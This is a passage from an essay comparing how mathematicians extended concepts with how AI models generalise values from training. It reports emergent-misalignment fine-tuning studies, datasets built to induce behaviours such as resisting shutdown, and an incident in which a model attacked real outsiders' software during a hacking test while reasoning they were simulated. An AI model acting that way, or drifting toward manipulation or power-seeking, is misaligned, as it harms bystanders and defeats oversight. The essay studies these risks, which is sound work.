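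Still, a model could in principle play the malicious character only when the subject was programming. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models can learn the narrow rule but that the broad one is more stable and more efficient. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier report on the same work, explains that to get the narrow rule, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. This penalty is a tie-breaking condition that favours keeping old answers. The researchers measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc's algorithm also uses. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

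A reader of the earlier report suggested why the broad rule might fit even the medical examples better than the narrow one. Training penalises a model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the example answer. Suppose the broad rule always gives the bad example answer a probability of ½, for a penalty of about 0.69. The narrow rule gives the same probability when it correctly identifies a question as medical. But if it misses one medical question in a hundred and gives that answer a probability of one in a million, the penalty for that question is about 13.8. This raises the narrow rule's average penalty to about 0.82, while the broad rule's stays at 0.69 because it doesn't depend on identifying the subject.

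The result also depends on the state of the model before fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. So neither the examples alone nor a general preference for simple rules determines the extension.

### Does a stated reason help?

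Developers want to know whether a model trained on principles, or on the reasons for them, handles new situations better than one trained only on examples. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues bears on this indirectly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment when the data framed the code as educational.

The replies still contained insecure code, but the request now gave a harmless reason for it. "Be malicious" no longer explained the examples as well, because a helpful teacher might write the same code. A reason can therefore change what a model learns from an act. But the reason here only kept the model from changing, which doesn't show that a model can learn a principle and apply it to cases its examples didn't cover.

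A few examples can also undo the damage. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless samples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Harmless samples worked even when they were unrelated to ethics.

### Bird names and other surprises

Later work on "weird generalization", by some of the same researchers as the insecure-code study, found similar jumps after training on data that seem to have no moral content. In the best-known example, they fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Someone from that century would use those names, so the examples fit a nineteenth-century speaker as well as they fit a narrow rule about birds.

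*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which models trained on examples of rejecting false statements also learned to reject some true ones. Adding examples of accepting true statements reduced the problem, much as moving a few coins did in CoinRun.

| Training examples | A narrow rule that fits | A broader rule that also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Write insecure code | Be malicious |
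| Outdated bird names | Use old names for birds | Speak as someone from the nineteenth century |
| Rejections of false statements | Reject what is false | Reject what people say |

People are poor at predicting such effects. In a preregistered survey, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on a larger scale in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but each cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour the data would cause 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

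These figures don't measure how often ordinary training has surprising effects, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would surprise a reader. But such effects do occur outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, and that unexpectedly made the model more dishonest.

How far a character spreads may be easier to predict than which character a model will adopt. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a trained character inside and outside the subject of their training. It converted the percentages to positions on a bell curve and found that the two rates followed roughly the same line across five models. Someone who knows that a model has learned to be reckless about medicine could then estimate how reckless it will be about sports. But they would first have to know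 that the model had learned recklessness rather than another trait that fits the same examples.

### Knowing and acting

A model can also apply a concept to a new case the way people would but then not act on its answer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, the model treated them as simulated characters.

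Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. Before the attack, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real outsider. With each version of the summary, they let the model carry on with its task and separately asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

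With about four additions, the model described the attack as harmful and against the rules more than half the time. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which may be why it behaved well.

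While working on the task, Mythos 5 often argued that the target was simulated, so it would be too simple to say that it knew the truth and ignored it. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked about the target, and every one favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. If confusion alone had caused the errors, we would expect some of them to favour stopping. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though they had little information about the training. They also caution that their evidence comes only from simulated hacking tasks and relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

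A tester who had only asked the model questions would have concluded that it could apply "harm to a real person" to this case. This is a problem for any method that checks an extension by asking a model for its verdict. It also limits what we can learn from the plucked-chicken test, which asks a model to judge a story rather than to act.

### How human-like must the extension be?

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes a similar distinction between capability and disposition. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI systems will often have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that they must be both able and disposed to do so in ways people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced systems to acquire the ability by default and worries more about the disposition. The results from Mythos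 5 support this view, although recognising harm to a bystander takes very little philosophical ability.

Carlsmith's argument starts from what philosophers do when they analyse a concept. They might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then look for cases where this definition gives the wrong answer. They then revise either the definition or their judgement of the case until the two agree. The familiar cases are like training data, and the philosopher is extending the concept beyond them.

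There may be no objectively correct way to extend moral values to new questions. People who start from the same moral practices could reach different answers about whether to use pigs in medical experiments. Those who care about the answer may want it to come from their own way of reflecting, even if they can't precisely describe how they reflect. Carlsmith therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. But people reflect differently, so someone still has to decide whose way of reflecting an AI should follow.

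Carlsmith doesn't think the match has to be exact. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, called "schmonesty". The AI could still be honest in every case that matters, as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can be. Many borderline cases also matter less because they are borderline. If you value life and come across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, you may not need to decide whether it is alive. And an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill people or escape from its developers' control.

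In an earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) gives the reasoning behind this tolerance. He argues that we should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, rather than systems we would trust to pursue their own long-term goals without limit. Such a system mainly has to reject opportunities to go rogue, and it could do that even with somewhat alien motives. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. But Carlsmith concedes that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations, and thinks that relying on them in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

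The tolerance shrinks when a case is both subtle and important. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A very capable AI will influence people in ways they can't follow, so they can't check each case themselves, and the AI has to extend the concept for them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) shows how this could go wrong with the related concept of consent. In training, users who gave explicit approval were also choosing freely. But an assistant trained to get that approval might also learn to win users' trust until they approve things they would otherwise have refused.

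For such cases, Carlsmith suggests building systems that don't go rogue, and using their help, before trusting any system with delicate philosophical questions. A reader objected that AIs might become better than people at most things while remaining bad at philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to stop.

### When values become simpler

In *Value systematization*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raises a different worry, that an agent may come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Utilitarians, for example, replace many separate moral intuitions with concern for total welfare. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. But scientists have to weigh simplicity against the data, while an agent simplifying its values has to weigh it only against its wish to keep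 the values it has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

Ngo expects early training to produce a mixture of values, most of them acceptable. The danger is that a broader value might later unify them. An AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people in general. One that values curiosity and access to tools might come to value power. The new value would still lead to much of the old behaviour, so developers might not notice the change until the AI met a situation where the old and new values led to different actions.

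Emergent misalignment provides some support for this worry, since training in those experiments favoured a broad rule over one that preserved more of the old behaviour. But the researchers supplied harmful examples, and they didn't test whether a model would drift from mostly good values, as Ngo's scenario requires.

Ngo also describes an opposite process, *concretization*, in which values become narrower. An AI that learned to acquire resources in general, and was then trained only where money was available, might come to care only about money. Systematization isn't always bad, since people have used it to extend their concern from those around them to strangers. Ngo expects advanced AIs to be more conservative than people because they have more room to store complicated values.

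Carlsmith and Ngo agree about more than it may seem. The reflection that Carlsmith wants AIs to imitate also involves weighing intuitions against simple principles, and some people who reflect this way become utilitarians. Human-like philosophy would protect against the drift Ngo describes only if the AI also gave old judgements about as much weight as people would want. In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers had to add that weight themselves, as a penalty.

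### Can models form new concepts?

Some of the mathematical extensions in earlier sections required a concept that nobody had yet. For example, mathematicians named associativity only after they found a multiplication that lacked it. AI systems now prove major theorems, but a proof can rely entirely on existing concepts, so this doesn't show whether the systems can also form good new ones.

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) uses an old puzzle to explain why the difference matters. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying one arrangement after another teaches you almost nothing. The puzzle doesn't mention colour, but if you colour the squares as on an ordinary chessboard, each domino covers one square of each colour, and the two missing corners have the same colour. That leaves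 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement works.

Asvin G. defines a concept as anything that reshapes the search for a solution in this way. The essay argues that language models have strong prior knowledge and can search, but their concepts stay fixed while they work on a problem. I doubt this follows from how the models work. A model's weights stay fixed, but it can write down a new definition in its reasoning and use it in later steps. Such a definition seems to meet the essay's own test for a concept.

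In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) argues that a system that only recombines existing ideas could never introduce a new kind of mathematical object, however long it searched. Many successful AI systems have searched for a kind of object that the problem already names, such as a larger set with a given property. Évariste Galois introduced a new kind when he asked why some fifth-degree equations have solutions in terms of roots and others don't, and associated each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions. Gangloff conjectures that current models only recombine ideas, but admits that this hasn't been proved.

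Both essays predate the major AI proofs of autumn 2026. To use those proofs as evidence, mathematicians would have to check whether any of the definitions in them are useful for other problems. Galois's groups turned out to be, but only after other mathematicians had worked with them for decades.

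## What the cases have in common, and where values differ from numbers

Mathematicians took decades to find out how useful Galois's groups were, and many of their extensions of concepts took as long to settle. In the table, "split" means that people kept more than one successor to the original concept.

| Case | Laws wanted | Given up | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative numbers | the equations of arithmetic, an answer to every subtraction | answers that are always counting numbers | forced | the laws people kept |
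| Quaternions | the law of the moduli, for use in space | commutative multiplication | chosen | uses in geometry and mechanics |
| Absolute value | product law, triangle inequality, old sizes | different laws in different successors | split | what people want to measure |
| Irrational powers | addition law | counting copies | chosen | steady growth |
| Logarithms of negative numbers | addition law, one logarithm per number | one or the other | split | whether a calculation needs a single answer |
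| Factorial | recurrence, a value everywhere | values at the negative whole numbers | chosen | a long record of use |
| Size of infinite sets | pairing, part–whole | one or the other | split | fruitfulness, so far in Cantor's favour |
| Length | additivity for infinite lists, a length for every set | a length for every set | chosen | the needs of calculus and probability |
| Welfare of infinitely many people | Pareto, full anonymity, completeness | disputed | unsettled | nothing yet |
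| A goal in a new world model | old utilities, matching predictions | some old distinctions | often several maps | the designer, or chance |
| The moved coin | reward in training | the coin itself | chosen | training, unless people add examples |
| Fine-tuned language models | the example answers, old behaviour elsewhere | old behaviour elsewhere | chosen | which rule training favours |

Only one row is marked "forced", and even there people had first decided to keep the restoring law. When the laws they wanted conflicted or allowed several answers, mathematicians mostly chose by what they needed to calculate. Theorems that supported the choice came later, if at all. In the last two rows, training selected a rule without anyone weighing the laws against each other, and researchers found out afterwards which rule it had selected.

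### Frege's objection to piecemeal definition

Frege thought that mathematicians had no right to extend concepts the way they did. *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1960) contains a passage from 1903 against "piecemeal definition", the practice of defining a symbol only for positive whole numbers, proving theorems with it, and later defining it again for a wider domain. Frege argued that if the first definition was complete, the second either repeats it or contradicts it. If the first was incomplete, nobody should have used it in a proof.

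Among the positive whole numbers, for example, we can prove that 9 has only one square root. The theorem fails once we admit −3. Frege asked how we could know that we would never have to recognise four square roots of 9, or more than two of −1. In the double numbers, which have a unit e with e² = 1, 9 does have four square roots: 3, −3, 3e and −3e. In the quaternions, −1 has infinitely many.

Frege admitted that piecemeal definition had been almost unavoidable as the domain of numbers grew. Peano defended it, arguing that a symbol such as + needs a new definition for each new kind of object, because the properties its old uses share don't determine its results for the new objects. Frege replied that a practical need doesn't change what logic requires. He proposed keeping the old symbol for the old domain and introducing a new symbol for the wider concept. Mathematicians could then study how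 the two were related without endangering any earlier theorem.

This remedy would be useful for goals too. Suppose people have approved a system that prevents suffering, and the system then redefines suffering in terms of a new world model. If the new concept has a new name, nobody can assume that the old approval covers it. But the new name doesn't determine which of the two concepts the system should act on.

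Frege also required every function to have a value for every object, so that even "the half of the Moon" would need a definite meaning. Most mathematicians instead state a function's domain and leave it undefined elsewhere. Lean, a program that checks proofs, comes closer to what Frege wanted. Division in Lean has to return a number for every pair of numbers, so Lean's mathematical library sets 1/0 to 0. This is safe in proofs because theorems that need a nonzero divisor include that condition. But an agent that treated such a placeholder as a real answer could do a lot of harm.

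### Buzaglo's forced expansions

Buzaglo wanted a logic in which concepts could grow without the faults that Frege described. Bellomo (2016), in *Theories of size for infinite collections*, sets out the formal idea:

1. Start with some objects and a function that gives an ordinary value for some of them and a special mark, X, for the rest. X means "undefined".
2. An *expansion* keeps every ordinary value and may replace some of the Xs.
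3. A set of laws *forces* an expansion if the expansion obeys them and agrees with every other expansion that obeys them, wherever both give a value.
4. An expansion is *strongly forced* if, in addition, no other set of laws forces an expansion that conflicts with it.

Subtraction shows how strict the last condition is. Suppose we already have the negative numbers and can add them, but 3 − 5 is still X. The restoring law forces the answer −2, while the laws behind the distance rule and the baker's rule force 2 and 0 respectively. All three expansions are forced, but none is strongly forced because the laws force different answers.

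If we take the definition literally, hardly any expansion is strongly forced. The sentence "if 3 − 5 has a value, it is 7" is true on the old domain because 3 − 5 has no value there, and it forces the answer 7. To make the condition useful, someone has to judge which laws deserve consideration, because logic only determines what follows from that judgement.

Bellomo applies the definitions to infinite sets and concludes that Cantor's sizes and the numerosities are both forced, but neither is strongly forced. The claim about numerosities goes too far if the only law is the part–whole principle, since that principle leaves open whether there are as many even numbers as odd ones. But it does force there to be fewer even numbers than counting numbers. Cantor's answer is that there are equally many, so his sizes are not strongly forced. Luca Incurvati, one of Bellomo's supervisors, pointed out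 that a defender of Cantor could treat pairing as part of the concept of number, rather than as one law among several. Bellomo answers that the defender would still have to show that this holds for infinite sets.

Buzaglo (2001), in *Gödel's argument*, reads Gödel as claiming that forced expansions prove that concepts exist and that we can perceive them. If the same were true of values, there might be a right successor to "suffering" for us to discover. The three answers to 3 − 5 are a reason for caution, because each set of laws forces a different concept.

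### Lakatos's monsters and Waismann's open texture

Buzaglo's method starts from a list of laws, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos doubted that mathematicians know what their laws cover until awkward cases turn up. His *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in the 1960s, is a dialogue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Euler had noticed that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat.

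The students in the dialogue then produce what Lakatos calls monsters:

- A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.
- A square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One student responds by *monster-barring*, or redefining "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one. This saves the theorem, but the next monster will require another definition. A more cautious student limits the theorem to solids without dents or holes, which excludes many solids that satisfy the formula. Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof fails. Neither monster can be stretched flat after a face is removed, so the theorem should be about the solids that can. Later mathematicians used Euler's number to classify surfaces, and in that classification the picture frame's 0 means that it has one hole.

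Monster-barring is tempting in ethics too, since someone who wants to save a moral principle from a troubling case can always decide that the victim was never really a person. Using Lakatos's preferred method, we would instead ask why the principle worked well in familiar cases, and whether that reason applies to the new one. Moral principles rarely have proofs whose steps we can check, but people can often give reasons for them.

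The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that no definition could anticipate every case. In a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*, he asked what we would say about a cat that grew gigantic or came back to life. He called this possibility of unforeseen cases *open texture*. It differs from vagueness because we know in advance that "heap" has borderline cases, while "cat" can seem clear until something unexpected happens.

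Waismann thought mathematics was different, since a description of a triangle by its three sides leaves nothing out. That is true once mathematicians have fixed their definitions, but "polyhedron" had open texture before they did. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied the idea of open texture to law. A rule against vehicles in a park doesn't settle whether a toy car counts. Courts decide such cases as they arise and allow appeals, so they don't need a definition that covers everything in advance. This is encouraging for anyone designing an AI system, as long as the hard cases arrive slowly enough for people to consider them.

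### Wittgenstein on questions without answers

Lakatos's students argue as if it were already settled whether the hollow cube is a polyhedron. Wittgenstein thought that a mathematical question may not have a clear sense until a proof gives it one. *Wittgenstein and concept-extension in mathematics* (Wheeler, 2025) distinguishes proofs that form new concepts from proofs that extend old ones. Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers formed a new concept, because nobody had known what it would mean for a collection to be too large to list. The proof that a triangle's angles add up to 180° extended an old one, because people could already recognise triangles and measure their angles.

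Wheeler uses "extend" more broadly than Buzaglo does, since it covers the second proof, which adds a property to the concept of a triangle but no new triangles. Triangles on a sphere are new cases. If you travel from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole, your path is a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270°. Wheeler counts this as an extension because we understand such triangles through flat ones. But before non-Euclidean geometry, a question about them would have made almost no sense to a geometer.

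Wheeler also passes on a warning from the philosopher James Conant that extending a concept can be less like adding a room to a house than like changing the house's layout. Commutativity, for example, had seemed part of what multiplying means, but after quaternions mathematicians came to see it as a property that only some number systems have.

If Wittgenstein was right about mathematics and values are similar, there may be no fact yet about what our concept of suffering implies for a kind of mind that nobody has imagined. An AI that correctly predicted our verdict would be predicting a decision, and that decision might depend on how someone described the case to us. If the AI gave the description, it could influence the answer while appearing only to report it.

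### Fruitful concepts

Mathematicians often defend a definition by calling it fruitful. *Frege on the Fruitfulness of Definitions* explains that Frege called a definition unfruitful if we could leave it out without breaking any chain of proofs. *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) treats a claim of fruitfulness as a prediction, usually unspoken, that an approach will lead to further discoveries, so the claim can turn out to be wrong.

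An example in Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) shows how a fruitful extension can explain a fact about the old domain. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². School algebra proves this but leaves it mysterious. With complex numbers, it follows from the law of the moduli, that the length of a product is the product of the lengths. The squared lengths of 2 + i and 3 + 2i are 5 and 13, so the squared length of their product, 4 + 7i, must be 65.

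A wider domain can also show which of two definitions mattered all along. Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* discusses two definitions of a prime number. The one taught at school says that a prime is a number other than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The other says that a prime is a number other than 1 that, whenever it divides a product, divides one of the factors. The two definitions pick out the same positive whole numbers. But among numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole, 2 satisfies the first definition and not the second. It divides 6, which is (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but it divides neither factor.

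Number theorists chose the second definition of "prime" because the most important facts about primes depend on it. Tappenden compares this to a scientific discovery about what primes really are. We could conceivably make a similar discovery about death or consent, if some of the features we have always found together turn out to explain why we cared about the others.

Mathematicians can take a long time to recognise that a definition is natural. The Legendre symbol for a prime such as 5 is 0 for multiples of 5, 1 for other numbers that leave the same remainder as a square when divided by 5, and −1 for the rest. So 1 and 4 get 1, while 2 and 3 get −1. The symbol turned out to be natural, even though its definition looks like three rules stuck together for convenience. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, and nearly two centuries of research led to the Artin symbol, a much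 more general function that includes the Legendre symbol as a special case. Tappenden concludes that we have to do the mathematics to find out whether a concept is natural, because we can't tell from the form of its definition.

Heuer gives a less flattering account of success, based on a study of infinite graphs, which are networks with infinitely many points. Mathematicians wanted an equivalent for these graphs of a cycle, a path that returns to its start. They first tried a path that is endless in both directions, then replaced it with a definition based on topology, which fitted better with the rest of mathematics and helped them prove publishable results. Heuer argues that mathematicians sometimes create such parallels between domains deliberately, so that old theorems will carry over.

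### Testing the comparison with values

Mathematicians can keep rival successors to a concept under different names, but an agent has to act. Some users of mathematics also need a single answer. A calculator has to display something for (−8)^(1/3), and its programmers might choose −2 or the principal value, about 1 + 1.73i. Either choice is harmless if the manual explains it, because users can correct for it, but a person harmed by an arbitrary moral choice can't do that. An agent could hedge, for example with Armstrong's conservative mix, or keep the rivals separate and ask somebody when they give different answers. These methods reduce the difference between mathematics and values, but only when a compromise exists or there is time to ask.

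A more serious problem is that morality has no agreed counterpart to fruitfulness. People who dislike a definition can still check the proofs it leads to. A moral principle can unify earlier verdicts, much as complex numbers explained the sums of squares, and it can help people notice a wrong they had overlooked. But people who reject the principle may deny that this was a wrong. Adopting a value also changes the people who later judge it, so a society that came to value obedience above everything else would probably approve of the change afterwards.

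Mathematicians with different interests accept the same proofs, and Euler's value for (½)! gives the correct length of a line whatever anyone thinks of it. One could still argue that mathematical standards depend on people too, since the pressure to publish is human and Corfield asks whether natural mathematical concepts vary with human interests. In ethics, the nearest substitute for such proofs and calculations may be agreement among people who started from different moral views, which is worth having but is a weaker test.

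Mathematicians can also withdraw a bad definition. *Character and object* (Avigad and Morris, 2018) describes how mathematicians have often accepted new methods and objects, including negative and complex numbers. They resisted at first, then used the new objects tentatively, often as shorthand for longer arguments that avoided them, and relaxed with experience. Avigad and Morris consider this caution rational. Early checks against the old methods also reassured mathematicians that if the new methods caused trouble, they could restrict them and keep the useful part.

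Some results, such as a death, cannot be reversed, so a designer can copy the mathematicians' caution by first letting a system use a new extension only in simulations, or where people can reverse the results. But the system then has to recognise which results are reversible, and that concept can splinter as well. For example, it is unclear whether a species is lost for good if we store its DNA and let the last animals die. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient needs treatment today.

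Another difference comes from optimisation. Lebesgue's theory works well partly because surveyors never look for Vitali's set. But an agent that maximises a score looks for the option with the highest score, even if that score is wrong. Suppose it has 1,000 options, worth between 0 and 10, and its extended values are correct for 999 of them but assign 100 to one that is worth 0. The average error is only 0.1, but the agent will choose the wrongly scored option every time, while an agent choosing at random would do so once in a thousand times on average.

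Agents don't have to maximise. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best. An agent that chose from the top tenth of these options would pick the bad one only 1 time in 100. But it would also miss some of the benefit of the options that really are best, and over 100 such choices it would still probably make the mistake at least once. Mathematicians look for the worst cases too, as Lakatos's students do, but their counterexamples do no harm because they exist only on paper. Designers can try to find the cases a system would handle badly in the same way, before it acts on them.

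Finally, mathematicians judged their extensions themselves, while an AI might extend values in ways that people can't check. Mathematicians already accept some results that nobody can check by hand. Avigad mentions computer-generated proofs that take up terabytes. People can trust such a proof if a simple program checks every step, but they still have to read the definitions to know what it proves. Similarly, in domains where a program can test the laws that people wrote down, it could check whether an extended value obeys them. People would still have to judge whether those were the right laws, and they couldn't do that if the laws referred to things that only the AI understood.

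### What carries over

Stating the laws before extending a concept is still good advice despite these objections, and it matters more for values than for numbers. If designers write down the properties that a successor to "consent" must keep, other people can object before a system acts on the new concept. The list will be incomplete. Hamilton relied on associativity before it had a name, and Cauchy's proof depended on an assumption about polyhedra that nobody had stated. Designers should therefore keep the list open to revision and record which laws they would give up first.

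It also helps to look for cases where the rival extensions give different answers. Three ideas of subtraction give different answers for 3 − 5, and two ideas of a prime give different answers about whether 2 is prime. A designer who has found such a case can ask people about it directly, without asking them for a complete theory.

Leaving some cases undefined is good advice too, but an agent needs instructions for what to do when it reaches one. Suppose a system scores each state by the suffering in it, from 0 for none downwards, and a programmer fills the undefined states with 0, as Lean's library does for 1/0. The system will then prefer a state in which "suffering" has no meaning to one in which somebody has a headache, so it will have a reason to bring about changes that make the word meaningless. If the programmer used a very low score instead, the system might refuse to do anything,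 because nearly every action has some chance of leading to an undefined state. It would be safer for the system to treat "undefined" as a signal to stop and ask and, if nobody answers, to take a default action that people have approved in advance.
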